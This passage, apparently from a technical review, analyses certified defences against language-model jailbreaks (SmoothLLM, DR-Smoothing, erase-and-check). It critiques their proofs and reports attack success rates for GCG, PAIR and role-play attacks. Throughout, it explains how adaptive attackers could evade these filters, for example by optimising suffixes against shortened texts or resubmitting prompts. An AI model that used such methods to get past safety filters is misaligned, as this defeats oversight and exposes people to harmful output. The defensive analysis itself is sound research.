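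Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide because it changes characters at random and takes a vote. The researchers therefore built a substitute that perturbs tokens instead of characters and averages the attack's objective over the copies. They optimised suffixes against this substitute and tested them on SmoothLLM with ten copies. The new suffixes were no more effective than ordinary GCG suffixes.

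This is useful evidence against one way of adapting GCG, but it doesn't show that adaptive attacks fail in general. The substitute perturbs only the suffix, while SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt, so an attack that works on the substitute may not work on SmoothLLM. An attacker could also run PAIR directly against the defended system, because PAIR needs only the model's answers and no gradients.

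Another argument for SmoothLLM is that it needs far fewer queries than the attack. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM makes ten to answer a prompt containing it. Robey and colleagues put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, although with ten copies the ratio is 25,600, or between four and five orders. The comparison also omits harmless traffic. The defender has to make ten queries for every prompt, while the attacker can run the search once and submit the suffix repeatedly.

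### The variant that answers the original prompt

Perturbed prompts tend to produce worse answers. Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing two steps of the algorithm. They raised γ from one half to (N − 1)/N, so that the vote is 1 only if every copy jailbreaks the model. When the vote is 0, the wrapper returns the model's answer to the original prompt instead of its answer to one of the copies.

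As described, this variant sends most attack prompts to the raw model unchanged. Suppose a GCG prompt jailbreaks the raw model, but the model refuses nine of the ten perturbed copies. The vote is 0, so the wrapper sends the original prompt to the model and returns the harmful answer. If all ten copies jailbreak the model, the vote is 1 and the wrapper returns one of those harmful answers. The variant's ASR therefore could not be lower than the raw model's, apart from chance differences between answers.

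The measured rates contradict this. On Vicuna the variant reduced GCG's success from 58% to 0% and PAIR's from 82% to 43%. An appendix to the paper repeats the rule, including the condition that the vote equals zero, without explaining how the rule could produce these results.

One possible explanation is that the experiment used the opposite condition, so that the wrapper answered the original prompt only if the model complied with all ten copies and otherwise returned one of the refusals. This would make sense with the phrase-matching judge, because a harmless request would usually pass and a fragile attack would not. But the described rule fits another of the paper's findings, that the variant followed instructions as well as the undefended model at every value of q. If the judge labels harmless answers 0, the described rule always gives harmless users the undefended model's answer.

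The public *SmoothLLM* code (Robey, 2023) does not settle the matter, because it implements the ordinary majority vote and not the variant. Until someone reproduces the results with a stated rule, the low attack success rates are weak evidence for the variant, and an operator who follows the published description should expect no protection beyond the raw model's refusals.

The higher threshold would be useful without the original prompt. If the wrapper returned a perturbed copy's answer whenever at least one copy failed to jailbreak, the DSP would be 1 − (1 − α)^N. With ten copies and α = 0.3, this is 0.97, compared with 0.15 under majority voting. But the wrapper would also refuse more harmless requests. With the phrase-matching judge, if the model wrongly refused 5% of perturbed harmless copies, about 40% of harmless requests would produce at least one refusal, which the wrapper would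 return. Chen and colleagues accept a similar trade-off when they let a few alarms among many noisy copies block a prompt.

### The judge as a hidden premise

Both k-instability and the DSP are defined by the judge's label, so the guarantee limits harmful answers only if the judge labels them correctly. Suppose the DSP is 0.99 but 5% of the returned answers labelled 0 are harmful. The chance of returning a harmful answer could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, although the calculated failure rate is 1%.

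The phrase-matching judge produces both false positives and false negatives. With q = 20%, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. This reply was harmless but contained none of the listed phrases, so the judge counted it as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues use such errors to explain why more perturbation sometimes increased the measured ASR when there were few copies. They conclude that q should be small enough for the prompt to remain intelligible.

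The opposite error is more dangerous. A harmful answer that contains "As an AI" or even "Hello!" gets the label 0. In the code that Robey released, the same function labels the copies during the vote and scores the final answer. If it misses a harmful answer in the vote and the wrapper returns that answer, the evaluation also counts it as safe, so the experiment cannot detect this kind of failure. For PAIR, Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify harmful text, which avoids the crudest errors of phrase matching.

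With a judge that reliably recognised harmful answers, the operator could instead send the original prompt to the model once and block the answer if the judge classified it as harmful. This simpler defence would not depend on attacks being fragile. SmoothLLM is useful if perturbation leads the model to refuse attacks whose answers such a filter would miss. The baseline comparison on JBB-Behaviors did not include a filter on the model's answers, so it does not measure this benefit.

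## Replacing SmoothLLM's premise with a measured failure rate

SmoothLLM's proof holds only if an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its suffix change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra let the attack succeed in a small share of those cases, ε, which an operator can estimate from experiments. Real attacks are more likely to satisfy this relaxed premise. But the premise is about a single attack, and the experiments measure an average over many.

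### How attack success declines

Kumarappan and Mehrotra took 500 harmful requests from the work that introduced GCG and built attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using both GCG and PAIR. They changed increasing numbers of characters, by swaps or by patches, and measured the attack success rate (ASR). For every combination of model, attack and type of change, a curve of this form fitted the results well:

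ASR(k) = a·e^(−bk) + c.

The rate starts at a + c, falls faster when b is larger, and levels off at c instead of reaching zero. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted values are a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013 for swaps, and a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043 for patches. These values give the following rates.

| Changed characters (k) | ASR with swaps | ASR with patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
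| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

With no changes, the two rates should be equal. They differ by ten percentage points, so the curves are unreliable at that end.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the shape of the curve by supposing that a suffix depends on a few critical characters and that each change has the same chance p of hitting one. The chance that k changes all miss is then (1 − p)^k, which declines exponentially. For swaps, b = 0.376 implies p = 0.31, or about 31 critical characters in a suffix of 100, which is more than the few they suppose. (1 − p)^k also declines to zero as k grows, so something else must cause the floor c.

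They regard the gradual decline as strong evidence against k-instability. It does rule out one threshold shared by all suffixes, but the suffixes could have different thresholds. If one breaks at two changes, another at five and a third at twelve, each fails abruptly, as the strict premise requires, while their average success rate declines in steps. With enough suffixes, that average can look like a smooth exponential.

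PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports a similar difference on Vicuna. With ten copies and 10% disruption, character changes reduced GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR's only from 98% to between 72% and 78%.

### The relaxed premise and its bound

A suffix S is *(k, ε)-unstable* if the following holds:

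*among the wrapper's random copies in which at least k characters of S have changed, the share that jailbreak the model is at most ε.*

This definition covers the copies that SmoothLLM produces, including damage to the harmful request G. The original proof left out that damage. However, the experiments changed only the adversarial part of the prompt, so they measured a slightly different rate from the one defined.

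The bound on α, the chance that one copy fails to jailbreak, follows in two steps. Copies with fewer than k changes in the suffix get no credit, as if they all jailbroke the model. Of the remaining copies, at least a share 1 − ε fail. With h(i) again the chance that i of the M picked positions lie in the suffix,

α ≥ (1 − ε) Σ h(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

Putting this value into the binomial formula for SmoothLLM gives a lower bound on the defence success probability (DSP).

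Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that ε = 0 recovers the original certificate, which is nearly true, but their sum omits the factor b(i), which allows for random replacements that match the old character. With the factor restored, ε = 0 gives exactly the original α. Without it, the bound is slightly too high, by about 0.002 in the case study below if the alphabet has 100 characters.

### The case study

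In their worked example, an organisation wants Llama 2 to withstand GCG with a DSP of at least 95% and accepts ε = 0.05. The swap curve falls to 5% at 5.49 changes, so k = 6. The prompt has m = 240 characters, of which m_S = 100 form the suffix, and the wrapper picks M = 24 of the 240. On average ten of these lie in the suffix, and the chance of at least six is 0.978. Hence

α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

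A single copy gives a DSP of 0.929, which misses the target. Two copies give 1 − 0.071² = 0.995, because the attack succeeds only if both jailbreak the model. Ten copies give 0.99998. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, but by their formula two already meet the target.

The paper also calculates a higher α of 0.9496 by giving credit for copies with fewer than six changes, at the rates on the fitted curve. One copy still falls just short at this value, which is an estimate and not a proven bound because it relies on the curve being right.

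The result depends heavily on k. The case study uses k = 6, but one of the paper's charts uses k = 8 for the same prompt, and an attack that resists more changes would require an even higher value.

| Threshold k, with ε = 0.05 | Bound on α | DSP, 2 copies | DSP, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0.99998 |
| 8 | 0.820 | 0.968 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.553 | 0.800 | 0.745 |
| 11 | 0.390 | 0.628 | 0.341 |

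At k = 10, reaching 95% would take more than 200 copies. At k = 11 the bound on α is below one half, and no number of copies is enough.

Patches are harder to certify. Their attack success curve falls to 5% only at 28 changed characters, more than the 24 that the wrapper changes, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra use ε = 0.10 and k = 10 in their patch example. In a prompt with the case study's dimensions, 54% of patches miss the suffix and only 42% cover ten or more of its characters. The proven part of the bound is then 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38. Their patch formula gives a much higher value because it uses the fitted curve at zero changes, where 79% of attacks fail, and so counts attacks that never worked as successes for the wrapper.

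### One attack or the average of many

The definition of (k, ε)-instability concerns one suffix, and its probability comes from the wrapper's random changes. The fitted curve also averages over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of the perturbations, or that 5% of the attacks survive all of them. These cases affect a vote very differently, as the next table shows for three sets of attacks with the same average. The table assumes that every copy has enough changes.

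| Set of attacks | Stopped with 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack survives 5% of perturbations | 95% | 99.75% | 99.9997% | 100% |
| 1 attack in 20 survives all, the rest none | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 attack in 15 survives 75%, the rest none | 95% | 96.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% |

Only the average matters with one copy, but voting over more copies makes the more likely outcome for each attack even more likely. This is why the last set eventually falls below 95%. The case study's figure of 0.99998 therefore holds only if all attacks resemble those in the first row.

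The average alone gives a weaker guarantee. If the average survival rate is ε, at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of attacks fail, whatever the mixture of attacks and however many copies vote. An attack must succeed on more than half of its copies to win a vote, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most 2ε. For ε = 0.05, the guarantee is that at least 90% of attacks fail, which is below the organisation's target.

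Kumarappan and Mehrotra do not separate these cases. Their appendices contain more average curves, for both models and both attacks, but no results for individual suffixes. A good fit to the average cannot distinguish the cases, because all three sets in the table have the same average. On 500 prompts, a floor of 1.3% could come from six or seven attacks that always survive or from 500 attacks that each survive 1.3% of the time.

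The average may also include attacks that never worked. The swap curve starts at about 30%, which suggests that roughly 70% of the attack prompts failed even with no characters changed. If so, the survival rate at six changes among working attacks would be 4.4/30.5, or 14%, and k = 6 would not satisfy ε = 0.05 for them even on average.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* provides some evidence that a few attacks are unusually hard to stop. It tested its own wrapper on Llama 2 with GCG prompts. With patches, 1.0% of attacks succeeded against two copies and 0.8% against ten. If all prompts had the same survival rate, 1.0% against two copies would imply 10% per copy, and only about 0.015% should succeed against ten. However, these percentages rest on a handful of prompts and a wrapper other than SmoothLLM, and with swaps the rate fell from 0.5% to zero. The results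 therefore suggest that survival rates may differ between prompts, but they don't reliably measure by how much.

A direct test would perturb each suffix many times and report how often it survives. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure that could be used here called *union coverage*, the share of prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If each random perturbation counts as a variant, 20 perturbations per suffix would give a coverage of about 64% when every suffix survives 5% of the time, but only 5% when 5% of suffixes always survive and the rest never do.

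Pratap and colleagues avoid the average by using each prompt's own votes to bound its refusal rate. At their confidence level, this bound can exceed one half only if there are at least six copies and nearly all of them agree. Even then, it applies only to the prompt they tested.

### Where the floor could come from

Some attacks may succeed without their suffix, in which case changing the suffix would not stop them. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B without any attack and counted 30% as successes by phrase matching and 24% with a language-model judge.

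Under phrase matching, Llama 2's ASR on plain requests rose from 0% with one answer per request to 100% with 100 answers. Both results would be compatible with each answer having around a 4% chance of counting as a success, if that chance were the same for every request. This is close to the patch curve's floor of 4.3%, but the experiments differ in too many ways for the match to prove much. A vote would almost eliminate such occasional lapses.

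Judging errors may also contribute to the floor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the floor varies with how the jailbreak detector handles each model's outputs. If the detector mistakes confused replies for jailbreaks, as in the original SmoothLLM tests, part of the floor comes from harmless replies. The remaining possibility is that some attacks really do survive, as PAIR's higher floor suggests, and a vote cannot stop them. The height of the floor does not distinguish between these causes, so someone would have to read the surviving answers and repeat the same prompts.

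### What the relaxed certificate still assumes

The values of a, b and c apply to one model, one attack and one type of change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tell operators to refit them for each combination, and warn that their data cover only models with 7 billion parameters. An operator who calibrates on GCG therefore has a certificate for GCG suffixes like those in the calibration set, but not for role-play prompts. The framework is also hard to apply to PAIR, because PAIR adds no suffix and the paper does not explain which part of a PAIR prompt corresponds to S.

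The estimate of ε also needs a margin for sampling error. The swap curve gives 4.4% at six changes. If that rate came from 500 prompts with one result each, the true average could plausibly be about 6%, above the 5% that the organisation accepted. The fit may be more precise because it pools results from several values of k, but the case study uses the curve without a margin.

The threat model assumes that the attacker does not know the random changes and does not adapt the suffix while SmoothLLM is processing a prompt. An attacker can find suffixes that survive the changes without doing either, by trying many against the defended system and keeping those that succeed. The average survival rate in the calibration data may be 5%, but for these suffixes it could be close to 100%.

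*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports a test of this kind, in which PAIR refined its prompts against the defended model instead of the undefended one. SmoothLLM's ASR rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5. These increases are modest, but PAIR was already successful without adapting, and the test did not include an adaptive version of GCG.

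### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

The wrapper from that paper, DR-Smoothing, adds a repair step to SmoothLLM because a model may react unpredictably to scrambled text. It randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarising it. If most of the model's answers to these copies comply, the user receives its answer to the original prompt. Otherwise, the user receives one of the refusals. Harmless users thus get an answer to the prompt they wrote, but an attack that gets most copies answered also reaches the undefended model unchanged.

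The wrapper can choose the type of rewriting at random or with a small neural network trained on jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for both versions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that discovers and combines jailbreak strategies.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | DR-Smoothing, random | DR-Smoothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 95.2% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
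| Vicuna, PAIR | 98% | 52% | 36% | 20% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 52% | 51% | 38% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 49.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 56% | 34% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 64% | 56% | 49% | 31% |

The trained version also preserved usefulness much better than SmoothLLM. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with DR-Smoothing and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. When PAIR adapted to the trained version, its success rate rose only slightly, to 22% on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5. Part of the trained version's advantage may depend on the attacks resembling its training examples.

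The guarantee is a separate matter. Its theorem states that the DSP is at least 1 − δ if, for the prompt in question, a single disrupted and repaired copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For δ = 0.05 and ten copies, α must be at least 0.887. The paper calls this bound tight, but SmoothLLM's exact binomial formula gives the same 95% with an α of about 0.70. With two copies, the theorem requires an α of 1.37, which is impossible, so it guarantees nothing. The wrapper still performed well with two copies, holding GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to between 0.5% and 1.0%.

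The theorem does not depend on suffixes or thresholds, so it also applies to role-play prompts. But it assumes most of what an operator would want to prove, since a majority refusal is unsurprising when nearly nine copies in ten lead to a refusal. The measured rates also show that many attacks did not satisfy this premise. If the Vicuna tests used the standard ten copies and every prompt had an α of at least 0.887, the expected ASR would be at most 5%. Leaving aside sampling and judging errors, rates of 20% and 38% imply that about a sixth of the PAIR prompts and a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts had a lower α.

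To explain when α is large enough, the paper adds a second premise, α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, where q is the share of the prompt that the wrapper disrupts. L sets a minimum rate at which refusals must increase with q. The paper calls it a Lipschitz constant, but that term refers to a limit on how fast a function can change. If the model never refuses the undisturbed attack, L must be 17.7 for α to reach 0.887 at q = 5%. The paper does not measure L for any model or attack.

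The paper also argues that repair raises L because rewriting changes the prompt further. But its own plots of how the model represents prompts suggest the opposite, since prompts moved less when the defence succeeded than when it failed. The repair step may work because it turns a disguised request back into one the model recognises, but the proof does not cover that explanation.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra weakened SmoothLLM's premise, because every k-unstable suffix is also (k, ε)-unstable but the reverse is not true. DR-Smoothing mainly changes what the premise is about, from the number of changes that break an attack to the refusal rate that those changes produce. Both premises still concern the model's behaviour. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* stays closer to the original smoothing certificates, because it specifies the permitted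 attacks in advance by how many tokens change and how far those changes move the vectors that represent the tokens.

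## Erase-and-check and the premise that the attack can be cut out

The guarantees for SmoothLLM and its successors depend on how a model reacts to damaged text. *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025) proposed a wrapper called erase-and-check, whose main premise concerns only the prompt. It assumes that the attacker has added tokens to a harmful request and that deleting those tokens restores the request.

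### The procedure on a short prompt

In its simplest form, erase-and-check has two components, a safety filter and a maximum number d of tokens to delete:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Continue until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts.

Suppose an attacker adds three nonsense words to the request "Forge my landlord's signature". The table shows what might happen with d = 4 if every word is one token and the nonsense misleads the filter.

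| Tokens deleted | Text that the filter checks | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forge my landlord's signature plim vask torn | not harmful |
| 1 | Forge my landlord's signature plim vask | not harmful |
| 2 | Forge my landlord's signature plim | not harmful |
| 3 | Forge my landlord's signature | harmful |
| 4 | Forge my landlord's | not harmful |

Erase-and-check labels the original prompt harmful if even one check raises a flag. It works even when the end of the request is unknown, because it tries every possible end within its erasure limit.

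### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let P be a harmful request and S a suffix of at most d tokens. Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues states that, on average over any collection of harmful requests,

*Pr[erase-and-check flags P + S] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P].*

Since S has at most d tokens, one of the procedure's steps deletes exactly S and leaves P. Erase-and-check flags the whole prompt whenever the filter flags this remainder, so it flags P + S at least as often as the filter flags P. Averaging over the requests proves the theorem.

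This argument applies to each request separately, so it holds even if the attacker chooses a different suffix for every request, uses any search method and knows exactly how the filter works. It also makes the certificate easy to calculate, because this only requires running the filter on plain harmful requests and counting how many it flags, without constructing any attacks.

### Three places to add tokens

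The procedure above covers suffixes, and Kumar and colleagues define two broader modes for attackers who add tokens elsewhere. In insertion mode, the attacker puts one block of at most d tokens anywhere in the request, and the wrapper deletes each block of up to d tokens in turn. In infusion mode, the attacker scatters up to d tokens through the request, and the wrapper deletes each set of up to d tokens in turn. The proof is the same in each mode, because one of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added.

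The number of checks grows at very different rates in the three modes. For a prompt of n tokens, with n at least d, erase-and-check runs d + 1 checks in suffix mode, nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 in insertion mode, and the sum of C(n, i) from i = 0 to d in infusion mode. The next table applies these formulas to a 36-token prompt, about the length of an average AdvBench request with 20 tokens added.

| Mode | Checks with d = 6 | Checks with d = 20 |
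|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion | 202 | 531 |
| Infusion | 2.4 million | 55 billion |

Kumar and colleagues also extend insertion mode to several blocks. With k blocks, the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)^k, and the limit d applies to each block rather than to their combined length. They knew of no existing attack that needed infusion mode and included it to show that the method could handle future attacks.

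### The separate premises

The first of Theorem 1's three requirements is that the attacker keeps every token of the original request, in order. Replacing one word with a euphemism violates this requirement, because erase-and-check only deletes tokens and cannot restore the original word. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself to future work. Cheng and colleagues' smoothing certificate is meant to cover replaced tokens, but its proof supports only very small changes.

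The second premise is that the attacker adds at most d tokens, and only in the places that the chosen mode allows. A 25-token suffix violates this premise when d is 20, and so does a short prefix when the wrapper runs in suffix mode. The operator can raise d or choose a broader mode if it can run the extra checks, but long role-plays require too many. If a 16-token request appears word for word among 200 tokens of story, infusion mode covers the attack in principle, but the wrapper would have to check about 10^65 texts. If the story only implies the request, no value of d is large enough.

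The theorem also has a small gap because it treats the request and the suffix as separate lists of tokens, while the attacker sends characters. Characters attached directly to the last word of the request may merge with it into a single token, and then erasing tokens from the end can't leave exactly the request.

The third premise is that the filter recognises the plain request. The wrapper's guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on plain requests. If the filter flags a request only half the time, the theorem guarantees detection of the attacked version only half the time.

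### The certified figures

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. One was Llama 2, prompted to classify each text as harmful or not harmful. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained on examples of both kinds. The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 harmful requests that they had held back from training and validation. These detection rates are also the certified accuracies against every attack that the chosen mode covers.

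The DistilBERT result has limits unrelated to attacks. Even if the 120 requests are a random sample, finding no misses is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%. The training data may also have made the task easy, because a classifier could separate the harmful and harmless examples partly by style. The harmful ones were AdvBench requests, such as asking for instructions to commit fraud, while ChatGPT wrote the harmless ones, many of which ask for an explanation of a topic such as solar energy. The certificate does not cover vaguer or less familiar requests, on which a small classifier trained on at most 400 harmful and 400 harmless examples could do much worse.

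The Llama 2 filter can give different answers to the same prompt, so its 92% is an average over 60,000 trials and, as with SmoothLLM, an attacker can gain by resubmitting a prompt. DistilBERT always gives a prompt the same label, so resubmitting doesn't help, but a prompt that passes once will always pass.

### Why d affects the cost but not the certified accuracy

The certified accuracy is the same for d = 1 and d = 30 because it is the filter's accuracy on the unaltered request. Raising d only enlarges the set of attacks the figure covers. At d = 0, that set contains only the unaltered request.

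Checking each additional remainder takes time and increases the risk of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of remainders independently, it would block 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 41% with 531. Errors on overlapping texts are not independent, so the real increase is usually smaller. Kumar and colleagues reduced the increase further by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training. They instructed the Llama 2 filter to answer "not harmful" when a text was unclear, or short and incomplete.

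Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter. Deleting the last two words of "How can I make a bomb disposal robot" leaves a request that any filter should flag. The full prompt is that request plus a two-word suffix, and the guarantee of Theorem 1 covers harmless suffixes as well as adversarial ones, so every defence with that guarantee has to block it.

In suffix mode, the Llama 2 version passed more than 97% of harmless prompts, and the DistilBERT version more than 98%, for every d up to 30. An earlier version of the paper gave 94% for Llama 2 at d = 20. The table lists DistilBERT's results in the broader modes, measured on 120 harmless prompts with one A100 graphics processor.

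| Mode | Maximum tokens deleted | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

With Llama 2 as the filter, insertion mode was up to 40 times slower, so Kumar and colleagues deleted at most 12 tokens in that mode and three in infusion mode.

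Allowing longer deletions added almost no checks or false alarms in the insertion results because the test prompts were short. They averaged 14 tokens, and a prompt of that length has only 105 blocks to delete, 95 of which are no longer than ten tokens. Once d exceeds the length of the prompt, raising it adds no checks and no false alarms. A harmless 500-token prompt would need about 9,800 checks in insertion mode with d = 20.

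The times in the table imply that each check takes about three milliseconds, or slightly more. At that rate, the 500-token prompt would take around half a minute, even if checking time did not increase with length. A harmless 36-token prompt would take about two hours in infusion mode with d = 6. The false-alarm rates for harmless prompts of that length are also unknown, because the harmless test prompts had at most 33 tokens.

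### The comparison with smoothing

Randomized smoothing would require most of the remainders to look harmful, while erase-and-check requires only one. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by building a majority-vote version that checks the same d + 1 texts. They proved that the longest suffix it could certify is at most the smaller of f − 1 and d/2 (rounded down), where f is the number of texts the filter flags when the prompt is the plain request.

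With d = 20, the vote covers 21 texts, so the filter has to flag 11 for a majority. If the attacker adds ten tokens, ten of the texts still contain part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter flags none of them. It would then have to flag all of the other 11, which are the request and its ten shortened versions. But a harmful request is seldom recognisably harmful without its last ten tokens. If the filter flags only the request and its first five shortened versions, f is 6 and the formula limits the certificate to five tokens. Even five overstates the guarantee, because six flags out of 21 would not be a majority. Erase-and-check, by contrast, certifies all 20 tokens as long as the filter flags the request itself.

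On 50 AdvBench requests, erase-and-check's certified accuracy was well above this upper limit for suffixes of any meaningful length. The comparison concerns a vote over deletions, so it does not rule out better smoothing methods, such as Chen and colleagues' filter, which has a much lower threshold.

Erase-and-check can use such a low threshold because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so a harmless prompt may be blocked if somebody tampers with it. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This argument is convincing for a chatbot with a single user, but less so for an AI agent that reads web pages or emails, because a third party could add text to get the agent's legitimate work blocked.

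### What remains when the attack cannot be cut out

If none of the remainders is the plain request, Theorem 1 gives no bound. A weaker guarantee still holds, because the procedure also checks the whole prompt. For any prompt x,

*Pr[erase-and-check flags x] ≥ Pr[the filter flags x].*

Erase-and-check flags every prompt x that the filter flags, whatever happens to the remainders, and this holds without any premise about the attack. The extra checks can only add flags, so deleting more tokens cannot reduce detection. For the same reason, erase-and-check's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts can never be lower than the filter's. A majority vote can detect fewer harmful prompts than the filter alone, because votes on altered copies can outweigh a correct label on the original.

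When the premise holds, the inequality compares erase-and-check with the filter's accuracy on the plain request, which was 92% or 100% in these tests. The inequality for when the premise fails uses the filter's accuracy on the attack prompt as written, which the attacker can influence.

### How low the floor can be

Two variants of erase-and-check that need less computation show how little the filter may detect by itself. RandEC checks the whole prompt and a random selection of the texts left after erasing tokens. GreedyEC deletes one token at a time, choosing the token whose removal gives the text the highest harmfulness score from DistilBERT, and stops when the filter flags the result or after a set number of rounds. Neither has a certificate, because it may never check the request without the attack.

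Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to generate suffixes intended to make DistilBERT label harmful prompts as safe, and tested both variants against them. Each variant is just the filter when the deletions are switched off.

| Variant | Deletions | Detection of optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| RandEC | none | 0% at 20 tokens |
| RandEC | 30% of remainders checked | above 90% |
| GreedyEC | none | 0% at 12 tokens |
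| GreedyEC | nine rounds | above 94% for up to 20 tokens |

The same filter detected all of these requests without a suffix, but adding a dozen well-chosen tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. The guaranteed minimum can therefore be worthless for an attack outside the premise. The full procedure with d = 20 is certain to detect these suffixes because they are within its 20-token limit. An attacker with the same access who adds 40 tokens could look for a suffix whose first 20 tokens also mislead the filter, and the certificate would not rule out success.

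RandEC's success suggests that many attacks that violate the premise would still fail. With d = 20 and a 30% sampling rate, RandEC checks six of the 20 remainders. If the filter flagged only the plain request, RandEC would catch the attack 30% of the time. To catch more than 90% of attacks, the filter must flag more than five of the 20 remainders on average. Some of those probably still contain part of the suffix, which would mean that a shortened GCG suffix often stops working. Others may be shortened versions of the request.

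But the suffixes were optimised to mislead the filter only at full length. An attacker who expected deletions could also optimise the shortened versions to mislead it, and then RandEC might detect little more than the 30% it catches by finding the plain request. The full procedure would still detect as many attacks as before.

A third variant, GradEC, uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to delete. It detected 76% of the 20-token attacks after 100 rounds of optimisation.

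### From the filter to the raw model

A prompt that passes erase-and-check still has to get a harmful answer from the language model. If r(x) is the raw model's probability of giving one, and the filter and the model make their random choices independently, then

*probability of a harmful answer = (1 − Pr[erase-and-check flags x]) × r(x).*

When the deletions are useless, the defended system still performs at least as well as the filter alone. If the filter also misses the prompt, the model itself may still refuse. The DistilBERT tests measured only the filter's labels, so zero detection in those tests does not mean that every prompt would have produced a harmful answer. The attacker has to defeat both the filter and the model, and a suffix that misleads a small classifier may not work on a much larger model.

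The formula applies to a single prompt, and average rates over a set of prompts cannot be multiplied in the same way. Suppose the filter misses 80% of a set of role-plays and the model answers 25% of them. The share that gets past both could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Pratap and colleagues found the same attack success rate at every deletion depth they tried. Their claim that a model behaves as if undefended when its defence's premise fails applies to erase-and-check only when the filter flags nothing. For three of their six models, the attack success rate was higher with erase-and-check than without it, which the argument above does not predict.

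*JailbreakBench* (2024), the benchmark that contains JBB-Behaviors, tested erase-and-check with d = 20 and used Llama Guard to label the texts. The table gives the ASR without and with the wrapper. The template is a popular hand-written role-play, and the last attack combines another hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. The undefended rates differ from those in the SmoothLLM paper on the same benchmark, so figures from the two tables should not be mixed.

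| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 2% | 34% → 1% |
| Role-play template | 90% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GCG | 80% → 17% | 3% → 1% | 47% → 3% | 4% → 2% |
| Template with random search | 89% → 24% | 90% → 25% | 93% → 8% | 78% → 10% |

PAIR rewrites the request and the role-play attack surrounds it with a long story, so Theorem 1 covers neither. Erase-and-check still stopped almost all attacks of both kinds, and it did much better than the undefended model wherever that model was vulnerable. Llama 2 already refused both attacks, so adding erase-and-check could not show a benefit there.

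The 17% for GCG on Vicuna is more surprising, because GCG adds a suffix and usually limits it to 20 tokens. If the suffixes fitted within the limit and Llama Guard screened the prompts in the usual way, Theorem 1 implies that the misses occurred because Llama Guard did not flag the plain requests. This is plausible, since *JailbreakBench* uses harder requests than AdvBench, some of them borderline. When tested separately as a judge of prompts and answers, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the cases that human experts had labelled as jailbreaks. Alternatively, its tokeniser may have split the nonsense suffixes into more than 20 tokens.

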